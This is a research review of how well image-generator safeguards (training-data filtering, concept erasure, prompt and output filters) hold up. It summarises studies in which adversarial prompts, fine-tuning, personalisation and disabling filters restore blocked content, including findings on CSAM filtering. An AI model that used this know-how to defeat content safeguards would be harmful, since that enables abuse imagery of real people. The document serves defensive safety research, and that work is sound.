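# How Durable Are Safety Measures for Image Generators? Data Filtering, Unlearning and Generation-Time Safeguards Compared

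## What are the three stages of protection, and how is durability measured?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models learn whatever those collections contain, including explicit material, private content and copyrighted artistic styles (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). Researchers use "concept" to mean any kind of content that a developer may want to block, such as nudity, a person's likeness, an object or an artist's style.

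A developer can block a concept at three stages. They can leave images of it out of the training data, change the model after training, or check and steer the model while people use it. Most of these measures give some protection against a user who simply asks for the forbidden picture. They differ much more in durability, which is how much protection remains once someone words the request cleverly, trains the model further or deletes part of the code.

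### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most research on these safeguards concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. The best-studied family is Stable Diffusion, whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Each model has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. A denoiser predicts the noise in an unfinished image. An autoencoder converts between full-size images and a compressed form called the latent, so the denoiser has far fewer numbers to process.

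To make a picture, the program encodes the prompt as an embedding and draws a latent of pure random noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in that latent, the program subtracts some of it, and the two steps repeat, often around 50 times. Each time, the embedding enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which relate each region of the image to the words of the prompt. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels. A different random start gives a different picture from the same prompt, so a safeguard may hold on one attempt and fail on the next.

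During training, the program adds a known amount of noise ε to the latent of a real image and adjusts the denoiser to reduce the average squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖². Here z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the embedding of the caption, and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction of the noise. This objective is the same for wanted and unwanted content.

One more ingredient decides how closely the picture follows the words. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network both with and without the condition, by dropping the condition at random during training. At each step of generation the program then asks for two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

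ε̃ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here ∅ stands for the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w)ε(z, c) − wε(z), with s = 1 + w.) If the denoiser predicts 0.5 at some point in the latent with the prompt and 0.3 without it, the formula returns the ordinary prediction of 0.5 at s = 1, and 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.3 at s = 5. Higher values of s give better-looking images that match the prompt more closely but vary less. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). It is still in use, and Cloudflare's documentation for the hosted model FLUX.2 [flex] says users can set the scale between 1.5 and 10. The bracketed term in the formula is a direction from "any picture" towards "a picture of this", and it matters for safety because several safeguards reverse it for a chosen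 concept.

Newer models keep this structure but change its components. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces the U-Net, the older type of denoising network used in earlier versions, with a transformer. Microsoft's catalogue describes FLUX.1 Kontext as a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model and learns a path from noise to image. A safeguard that edits particular layers of a 2022 denoiser may need to be redesigned to work with either model.

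### Where the safeguards sit

The first stage is data filtering, in which the developer removes images of the concept from the training set before training the model. The drawback is slow feedback. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from scratch.

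In concept erasure, the developer changes a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model stops producing a concept. Machine unlearning has the stricter aim of making the model behave as if it had never learned the concept. An edited model that no longer draws something may have lost the content, or may still contain it but be blocked from producing it in the usual ways. A few test images are not enough to distinguish removal from suppression.

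Generation-time safeguards are the last stage and run each time someone uses the model. A prompt filter checks the request before it reaches the text encoder. Steering methods change the embedding or the guidance formula during denoising. An image classifier checks the finished picture and withholds it if necessary. Kim and Qi count steering as a form of concept erasure, but it does not change the weights, so its protection is lost when someone runs the same weights without it. Developers can use all three kinds together.

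### What a safeguard has to withstand

The mildest challenge is an ordinary prompt, which asks for the concept by name or mentions something that often accompanies it. An adversarial prompt is an input chosen because it gets past the safeguard. A person may find one by rewording, or a program may search for one, which can produce a raw embedding that corresponds to no readable text.

An erased concept can also return when the model receives part of a picture along with the words, such as an image with a gap to fill or one that another model has half finished. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that resistance to one type of input does not guarantee resistance to another. With the method RECE, an automated prompt attack brought the erased object or style back in 7.2% of images.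 When the erased model finished pictures that the original model had begun, taking over after 10 of 50 steps, the concept appeared in 45.4% of images, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. Part of the 45.4% comes from the test itself, because the original model had already sketched the concept into the unfinished picture.

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of images, and it changes the model's weights. People often do it for innocent reasons, such as teaching a model a product or a drawing style. Of the common techniques, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes the least computing power. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it to give W₀ + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million, and the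 result is a small file that users can swap in and out. Personalisation is fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular subject. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) needed only three to five pictures of a pet or an object to place it in new scenes.

Harmless fine-tuning can undo a safeguard by accident. In one case in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), a Stable Diffusion 1.4 model that had cars erased was trained further and then produced cars when asked for an aeroplane. This is called concept resurgence. Harmful fine-tuning deliberately uses the same tools to restore a blocked concept or add one the model never had. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

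The last challenge takes no skill in machine learning. If a prompt filter or image classifier is a separate piece of software, whoever runs the code can switch it off.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Who holds the weights determines which of these challenges can arise. A hosted model runs on the servers of the developer or a company acting for it, and users send requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it.

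| Challenge | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Possible | Possible |
| Adversarial prompts | Possible, by trial and error through the service | Possible, also by direct search using the weights |
| Visual context | Possible where the service accepts images | Possible, including half-finished latents |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Possible where the host offers it | Possible |
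| Harmful fine-tuning | Possible only through the host's own service, past its checks | Possible |
| Switching off the safeguard | Not possible for users | Possible |

The middle rows used to be simpler, but hosted services now accept images as well as text, and several also sell fine-tuning. FLUX.2 [flex], for example, accepts up to eight reference images. *Announcing the FLUX Pro Finetuning API* (2025) introduced fine-tuning for the hosted professional models of Black Forest Labs, the German company behind FLUX. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Train Adobe’s AI on Your Own Unique Photographic Style* (2026) reported that Adobe followed with a public beta in March 2026. Adobe's customised models run only on its own infrastructure. These hosts can inspect the training images before fine-tuning, although Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data among the unsolved problems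 of such services.

After release, hosts can also watch for misuse, close accounts, and patch or withdraw a model, but nobody can reliably recall copies of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in a similar closed one.

### Counting attempts, time and cost

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden content. Lu and colleagues used image classifiers to decide which attempts succeeded. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained without most pictures of children, used human raters to label images of a harmless stand-in concept.

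A success rate is easy to misread, because a person who fails can try again. Creţu and colleagues therefore convert it into a number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

If each attempt succeeds with probability r = 0.3, an attacker needs nine attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, since eight give 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942 and nine give 0.960. The number rises to 29 at r = 0.1 and 299 at r = 0.01. Even so, cutting the success rate from 30% to 1% adds little protection on a private machine, where 299 attempts take about 25 minutes at five seconds an image. It is a more serious obstacle on a hosted service, which can charge for each image and detect the repeated attempts.

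The formula holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and the attempts behind published averages often are not. If half the prompts in a test set succeed 60% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 30%, which suggests nine attempts. But a prompt from the first half needs only four, and a prompt from the second half will never succeed, however often it is repeated.

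Counting only attempts also leaves out the work of altering a model beforehand. Creţu and colleagues write the total effort as t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time to adapt the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one image, and Q is the number of attempts. For plain prompting, t₁ is zero. In their experiments with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design, LoRA fine-tuning took 16 minutes and personalisation took 36 minutes on a single graphics card. A hosted model without a fine-tuning service is safe to the extent that Q is very large. An open-weight model also needs a large t₁, ideally close to the effort of training a model from scratch, because a quick adaptation can bring Q back down.

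Other researchers measure the effort of adaptation in training steps, computing power or money, which makes results hard to compare. Step counts in particular can make a defence look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Measuring the damage to harmless uses

A model that produces only grey squares is perfectly safe but useless. Any claim of durability therefore also needs a figure for how much the safeguard has worsened the model for legitimate uses, and three measures of this are common.

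The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network, usually Inception-V3, turns every picture into a list of features. As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) explains, the method then fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to each set and computes the distance between the two:

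FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The μ terms are the average features of the real and generated images, the Σ terms describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better. FID remains the dominant benchmark for image generation, but a single number does not distinguish a loss of quality from a loss of variety, an objection that *CADMA* (2026) repeats. Research reviewed in *TRIG* (2026) found that resizing and compressing the images also changes the score, so FID values from different papers are a poor basis for ranking.

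The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP is a network that maps images and texts to embeddings in a shared space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. The original version, in *CLIPScore* (2021), also sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by 2.5. After a concept is erased, the score should be high for harmless prompts and low for prompts that ask for that concept.

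The most direct measure is accuracy on unrelated concepts, which is how often a classifier recognizes those concepts in images the safeguarded model was asked to make of them. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests this with 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. For example, after a model unlearns Van Gogh's style, the benchmark tests whether it can still produce the other 59 styles (in-domain retention) and still draw objects such as dogs and horses (cross-domain retention). None of the nine methods it compared came first on every measure.

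The choice of measure can change which method ranks best. On the same benchmark, *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that SalUn had the best average accuracy, 92.77%, but its FID of 61.05 was clearly worse than the 49.14 of the paper's own method. A method that does little damage to unrelated concepts can also give weak protection. Among the methods that Lu and colleagues tested, UCE, which edits cross-attention weights by formula, kept 75.0% accuracy on unrelated concepts, but a search for a suitable embedding brought the erased concept back in 71.2% of images. With gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept, the same search succeeded in only 0.6% of images, but accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%.

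None of these scores tests the definition of unlearning directly, because that requires comparison with a model that never saw the material. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) partly does this, using a comparison model made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the UnlearnCanvas images without the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned from web images that almost certainly include work by all three painters, so the comparison model has missed only the fine-tuning images in those styles. Researchers would have to train a model from scratch to ensure that it had never seen the painters' work. The original Stable Diffusion 1.x models took tens of thousands of GPU hours to train, and few researchers could repeat that for every concept they want to test.

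## Does removing images from the training data stop a model from producing them?

A fair test of data filtering compares two models trained from scratch in the same way, one with the concept in its training images and one without. Two research groups have run such tests at reduced scale. Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children, and Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, removed violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures. In both experiments, filtering made the unwanted images rarer but did not eliminate them. This is partly because filters miss some images, and partly because models can combine things they learned separately into a new picture or learn a missing concept later.

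### Why removing only the forbidden images may not be enough

The developer first chooses which concepts to remove, then trains the model only on images that depict none of them. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the obvious choice is to remove exactly that material. Developers can find known CSAM by comparing the digital fingerprints, called hashes, of training images with those of confirmed material.

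Text-to-image models combine concepts that they learned from different pictures. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that could draw a hedgehog using a calculator, a scene unlikely to have been in its training data. According to *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, the same ability may let a model combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. A training set without CSAM can therefore still teach a model both concepts. Thorn advises developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material in their training data. Polgar's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (2024) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI among the companies that joined the Safety by Design initiative.

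Friedrich and colleagues provide experimental evidence that removing unsafe images from the training data reduces unsafe output but does not eliminate it. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on different sets of about eight million synthetic images, varying the share of unsafe images. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which sought unsafe content, and used an image classifier to judge the results. With 9.6% unsafe images in the training set, the classifier flagged 26.4% of the output. With none, it still flagged 16.6%. Harmless prompts led to flagged images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training set, so filtering made a difference only for prompts that sought unsafe content.

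"None" here meant no images that one particular classifier had flagged as unsafe. The researchers built a stricter training set, discarding any image that at least one of four classifiers flagged, and trained again. The rate fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model was combining safe elements into unsafe scenes. They inferred this by elimination and did not trace any particular picture back to the elements it combined. Still, leftover unsafe images are unlikely to explain the result, because even in the less strictly filtered set, at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images.

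Removing unsafe images from the training data reduces some kinds of unsafe output more reliably than others. When Friedrich and colleagues removed them, nudity fell from 5.1% to 2.7% of all generated images. Hateful scenes and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the share of unsafe images in the training data. They suggest that a model has to see nudity to draw it well, whereas a humiliating scene depends on how ordinary elements fit together.

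### How much to remove, and how to define it

If a forbidden image combines two concepts, removing either one from the training data should in principle prevent a model from producing it. CSAM combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.x filtered out sexual content. Creţu and colleagues instead removed images of children, because sexually explicit conduct is hard to define and so hard to detect reliably.

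Nichol and colleagues took the more drastic step of removing images of people altogether before training a small version of GLIDE for release. They trained a classifier on several thousand labelled images and adjusted it to miss fewer than 1% of the images containing people. They also filtered out violent objects and two hate symbols. In their tests, adversarial prompts never got the model to draw a recognizable human. This is the strongest evidence that filtering can withstand such prompts, but the model was useless for most of what people want from an image generator. It also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data, probably because it had fewer images to learn from.

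Nichol and colleagues checked their people filter on a separate batch of 1,024 images and found no missed person, but a sample that small can't rule out a low miss rate. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero misses in about a thousand images is still compatible with a rate of three in a thousand, which would leave 300,000 pictures of people in a training set of 100 million images.

The concept also needs a definition that labellers can apply. Creţu and colleagues counted any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and pictures of only part of a body. A narrower definition would have left gaps, because a model can learn a shape from an artwork and the look of skin from photographs of adults. But with a broad definition, more images must be removed and more are hard to judge.

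### Finding the images

Inspecting billions of images by hand would be too expensive, so the developer needs an automatic detector. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20. Some estimated the age of each face. Others used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether a child was present. A third group used only the caption, either matching it against lists of words for children or giving it to a large language model.

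They tested these detectors on hand-labelled samples from two public collections of captioned web images. CC3M has 2.3 million images of varied subjects, with relatively clean captions. LAION-Face has 34.3 million images that all contain a human face, and its captions are much noisier. The CC3M sample contained only pictures of people, so the false alarms in the table are mostly adults mistaken for children.

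| Collection | Detector | Child images caught | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Best using captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Best using images only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Best using both, chosen as the filter | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Best using captions only | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Best using images only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Best using both | 92.4% | 13.3% |
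| LAION-Face | Detector chosen as the filter | 87.3% | 18.1% |

In the CC3M sample, adding a long list of caption words to the vision-language model raised the detection rate from about 90% to 93.9%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 13% to 35%. About two-thirds of the images that the best detector flagged in this sample contained no child.

Time and money also limited which filter the researchers could use. The best detector for LAION-Face relied on two commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400 to label the whole collection. They instead used the CC3M detector, which took nine days on eight graphics cards but missed more children.

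The number of child images a filter misses is N × p × (1 − d), where N is the number of images, p the share that show a child and d the detection rate. This gives 34.3 million × 0.119 × 0.127, or about 519,000 images, for LAION-Face and about 9,800 for CC3M. The filters removed more than a quarter of each collection, so the missed images made up roughly 2.1% of the remaining LAION-Face images and 0.6% of the remaining CC3M images.

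Small remainders like these matter because even a small share of unsafe images in the training set causes much of the increase in unsafe output that a larger share would. Friedrich and colleagues found that raising the unsafe share from zero to 1.2% added about four percentage points to the unsafe output, while a further eightfold increase, to 9.6%, added only about six more. A filter that leaves unsafe images at 1% of the training set therefore misses a good part of the reduction that a perfect filter would achieve.

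### Which parts of the model to train afresh

Filtering affects only the parts of a model that learn from the filtered data. The Stable Diffusion design has a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder, but developers usually train only the denoiser from scratch and use existing versions of the other two. Creţu and colleagues did the same, taking their text encoder from CLIP. Because CLIP had been trained on unfiltered data, the encoder could still turn the word "child" into a meaningful embedding even when the denoiser had been trained on few images of children.

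Adding an outside component to a filtered model can restore some of what the filter removed. When Nichol and colleagues used a public CLIP model to guide the filtered GLIDE, the combination produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. They add that the same CLIP model gave similar results with another public image generator, so the filtered GLIDE offered little new to someone who wanted to misuse it.

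Friedrich and colleagues measured the influence of the text encoder by training models on filtered data with the ordinary CLIP encoder and with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to weaken its representation of unsafe content. The share of unsafe images was 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP. This reduction of about five points is larger than the four points they gained by removing the last 1.2% of unsafe images from the training set. A developer who filters the training images can therefore easily reduce unsafe output further by also replacing the standard text encoder.

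### How many attempts the filter adds

To measure the effect of removing children from training data, Creţu and colleagues trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1.x design on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without the filter. The filtered and unfiltered versions started from the same initial weights and were trained on their data in the same order. The law and research ethics ruled out testing with CSAM, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change a person's appearance and can affect whether they look like a child. The filter removed children but left glasses in the data, just as a real child filter would leave adult sexual content.

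The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge 2,400 images, with about five people rating each image. Raters used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 to score how confident they were that the image showed a child wearing glasses. An attempt counted as a success for a rater who was at least slightly confident of this. Raters also estimated the child's age.

| Model and method | Attempts for a 95% chance, CC3M | Attempts for a 95% chance, LAION-Face | Mean apparent age, CC3M | Mean apparent age, LAION-Face |
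|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, simple prompts | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, simple prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated prompt search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | Baseline + 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an account from the German research centre where Creţu works, Koltermann (2026) puts the increase at up to about ten prompts. That suggests the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of roughly 23% per image, and nine to roughly 30%. The filter cut the success rate substantially, but a person who can make an image every few seconds would still succeed within about a minute.

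The figures for automated search make the attack look slightly easier than it is, because they include only the final images that the search returned and not those it generated along the way. This matters mainly on a hosted service, where every intermediate image adds to the cost and the risk of detection.

Filtering also made the children in the images look older. After adjusting for image quality and style, the researchers estimated that simple prompts produced children who looked 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face. The filtered models mostly drew teenagers. Because a picture of a 17-year-old counts as a success just as one of a five-year-old does, the number of attempts needed for a picture of a young child must have risen more steeply than the table shows. But sexual images of 15-year-olds are no less illegal.

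### Fine-tuning and personalisation

Creţu and colleagues then fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which are easier to obtain than pictures of the full unwanted concept, children wearing glasses. The models could already generate glasses. After fine-tuning, the filter no longer increased the number of attempts needed to produce the concept on LAION-Face, and it added only one on CC3M.

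Fine-tuning did not fully restore the unfiltered model's behavior. The children still looked older, by 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 years on LAION-Face after the same adjustments, and raters were slightly less confident that they were looking at a child wearing glasses. These differences are small, and the 16 minutes of fine-tuning took far less effort than training a model from scratch.

Personalisation further weakened the case for filtering. The researchers taught filtered and unfiltered models the faces of three child actors who became famous only after the training images were collected. For ethical reasons, five team members rather than paid strangers judged the resulting images. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of model in how clearly the images showed a child wearing glasses or how well they matched the particular child.

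The test covered only three children, with ten images of each per model, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. On CC3M, the filtered models scored 0.36 points lower on the seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true loss could be as large as about 0.8 points. By comparison, filtering lowered confidence by 2.4 points when people prompted the CC3M model without personalising it. Even with a loss of 0.8 points, personalisation would still be an effective way around the filter. This matters especially because personalisation targets real, identifiable children.

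### What a perfect filter would change

All these models were trained on some images of children, so a defender of filtering could blame the detector for missing them. Creţu and colleagues therefore chose a concept that could not have been in the model's training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and Sprigatito, a green cat Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. For this character, the model is equivalent to one trained on perfectly filtered data.

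The researchers prompted the model with the character's name and with 20 written descriptions, generating several images for each, but never obtained a recognizable Sprigatito. They then fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses, to test whether the model could combine the new concept with old ones. It did so in 87 of 100 images.

The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for kitten and the model had learned about cats, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. When they fine-tuned only the denoiser, the model learned to draw the character but could not reliably put glasses on it. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, the success rate was 85 of 100, almost the same as before.

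Prompting failed in this test, which suggests that a truly complete filter can protect a hosted model very well and agrees with what Nichol and colleagues found for people. But fine-tuning succeeded, which shows that a model can still learn a concept that was missing from its training data. A cartoon character with one fixed appearance is probably easier to teach than a category as varied as children, so the 87% should not be read as a forecast for other concepts. Even so, a model trained without images of children would still have been trained on images of adults, faces and clothing, which give fine-tuning a great deal to build on.

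### What else disappears with the children

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the parents, toys and playgrounds in them. Creţu and colleagues had every model generate 50 images for each of three related concepts, and again used human raters.

Filtering made the model much worse at generating playgrounds when it was trained on LAION-Face, where raters' confidence that the image showed one fell by 2.3 points. On CC3M the drop was small and not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the difference to the content of the datasets. LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children. More than half of the CC3M images contain no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

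After filtering, the women generated from the prompt "mother" looked older, by 12.5 years on CC3M and 8.8 years on LAION-Face. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often produced images of mothers with babies, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. Young mothers are more likely than older ones to appear in photographs with small children, so the filter removed more images of them. For the prompt "woman", apparent age did not change significantly on either collection, although the study's introduction suggests that young women became harder to generate. The filtered LAION-Face model did, however, produce more paintings and other stylised images of women.

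The researchers also tried a detector that raised fewer false alarms, with mixed results. Mothers in the LAION-Face images no longer looked significantly older, but playgrounds became harder to generate on CC3M, where the first filter had done no clear damage. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even a detector with no false alarms would remove images of playgrounds with children in them.

Standard quality scores largely failed to detect these changes. Creţu and colleagues used CMMD, a measure similar to FID, and found a significant change in only two of eight comparisons. Friedrich and colleagues also report no measurable loss of quality from filtering, with an FID of 28.1 for the fully filtered model and 27.9 for the one with 1.2% unsafe images. These results are good evidence that filtering does not damage a model broadly, but they provide little information about its effect on particular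 subjects that often appear beside the removed concept.

### How far the conclusion holds

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. They trained small models on far less data than commercial developers use. They think their estimates therefore overstate the filter's protection, since a larger dataset would contain more images of children that the filter missed, and a more capable model would make better use of them. They note that the LAION-Face model, which had the larger training set, needed fewer attempts than the CC3M model.

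That comparison is weakened by the fact that the filtered LAION-Face images also contained more than three times the proportion of children. Friedrich and colleagues tested the effects of proportion and number separately. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of eight million, 20.6% of the output was unsafe, compared with 26.2% for a set of one million. When they kept the proportion at 1.2%, the result was nearly the same for both set sizes. With a fixed amount of training, the share of unwanted images mattered, rather than their number. A billion-image collection with an equally good filter may therefore be no easier to misuse than a small one, though nobody has run this experiment at that scale.

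Model size seems to matter little. Friedrich and colleagues repeated their test with a model three times as large and found 16.3% unsafe output after filtering, compared with 16.6% for the smaller one.

Their work also helps answer the objection that Creţu and colleagues studied only one architecture, a design from 2022. Friedrich and colleagues used a flow-matching transformer, which is much closer to current models, and again found that filtering reduced unwanted output without ending it. Further training again weakened the protection, even though it wasn't intended to undo the filter. After fine-tuning on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, the filtered model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Unsafe output also rose in models trained on unsafe images, so the filtered model kept an advantage, but the gap between it and the most contaminated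 model shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

The stand-in concept is the hardest limitation to dismiss. Glasses are common, they sit on the face, and people of all ages wear them, so a model can easily add them to a child. Sexual content involves bodies and poses that may be harder to transfer from adults to children. If so, producing the real target would take more attempts than the test suggests. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ and that they cannot check this. Friedrich and colleagues did not test illegal content either, so their study cannot settle the question.

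The study also filtered out only one of the two kinds of content. If a developer removed both children and sexual content, an attacker would have to restore both, which would probably make simple prompting much harder. Filtering both would do less against someone with the weights, who could fine-tune on pictures of both kinds, although the extra effort has not been measured.

Given these limits, the conclusion about open-weight models is the better supported of the two. It rests on fine-tuning and personalisation, which worked on the small models, and on the Sprigatito test, which used a full-scale released model and assumed a flawless filter. "No protection" slightly overstates the measurements, because a difference in age remained, but getting around the filtering took only minutes.

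For hosted models, "limited" describes the imperfect filter that Creţu and colleagues tested without other safeguards. A commercial service would normally add prompt filters and image classifiers, and might be able to pay for better detection. If a filter raises the number of attempts a user needs from two to twelve, those other safeguards also have more chances to detect what the user is doing, but the researchers did not test such combinations. Outsiders can hardly test them either, because, as Creţu told Koltermann, many companies endorse the child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well they work.

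## What happened to released models trained on filtered data?

The controlled experiments on data filtering used small models that the researchers trained themselves. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model family, provides evidence at full scale. Three generations appeared within a year, and only the second was initially trained with a strict filter on sexual images. How people used them is the closest thing to a field trial of filtering, although much else also changed between generations.

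### Three generations of training data

The first two generations were trained on LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion web images and their captions that the nonprofit LAION compiled from a public web archive. Each entry includes a score from 0 to 1, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the image is NSFW ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual or violent material). Developers choose a threshold and discard every image that scores above it, so a lower threshold means a stricter filter.

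Stable Diffusion 1.x came out between August and October 2022. Its developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B that still contained sexual images. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, carried a warning that the dataset contained adult material and was unfit for products without further safety mechanisms. The release included an image classifier, but users could switch it off.

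Stability AI trained version 2.0, released that November, from scratch and set the threshold at 0.1, which its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes as conservative. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason, arguing that an open model could not safely contain both children and NSFW content, so one had to be removed. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that some users called this censorship, and that a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for an unrestricted model.

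Users also complained that prompts naming artists no longer worked. Mostaque said this had nothing to do with filtering. Version 2.0 had replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, whose LAION training data included far fewer artists and celebrities.

The filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 mistook many ordinary pictures of people for adult content. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and loosened it for version 2.1, only weeks after releasing 2.0. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, developers trained 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at a looser threshold of 0.98. The steps at 0.98 make up about 8% of the model's training.

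A beach photograph with a score of 0.6 would have been excluded from the data for 2.0 but allowed into the final training of 2.1. Stability AI wrote that the looser filter still removed adult content. However, LAION (2024) later chose a threshold of 0.45 to remove most NSFW images from the same collection. Version 2.1 is therefore best understood as a model that Stability AI trained on strictly filtered data and then fine-tuned on lightly filtered data.

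SDXL followed in July 2023. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's training data only as an "internal dataset" and does not mention NSFW filtering. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, think Stability AI had returned to training on NSFW images, based mainly on how heavily people used SDXL to make them. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* states that the company applies "robust filters" to the training data of every Stable Diffusion version it developed exclusively. Both accounts could be true if the SDXL filter was as loose as the one for 2.1, but nobody outside the company can tell without a published threshold.

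### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B also contained illegal material. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared the dataset's images with hashes of known child sexual abuse material, looked for close neighbours of the matches and ran classifiers, finding more than 3,200 suspected images. Child-protection organisations helped to verify the findings, and LAION withdrew the dataset.

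*Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that, until then, researchers had thought models could produce such material only by combining what they had learned from legal images. The Stanford group thought the abuse images probably also contributed directly, especially where the same victims appeared repeatedly. No experiment has isolated that contribution. The known abuse images are a tiny share of the collection, so combination is probably still the larger cause. Training on these images also wrongs the children they show, whatever the effect on the model.

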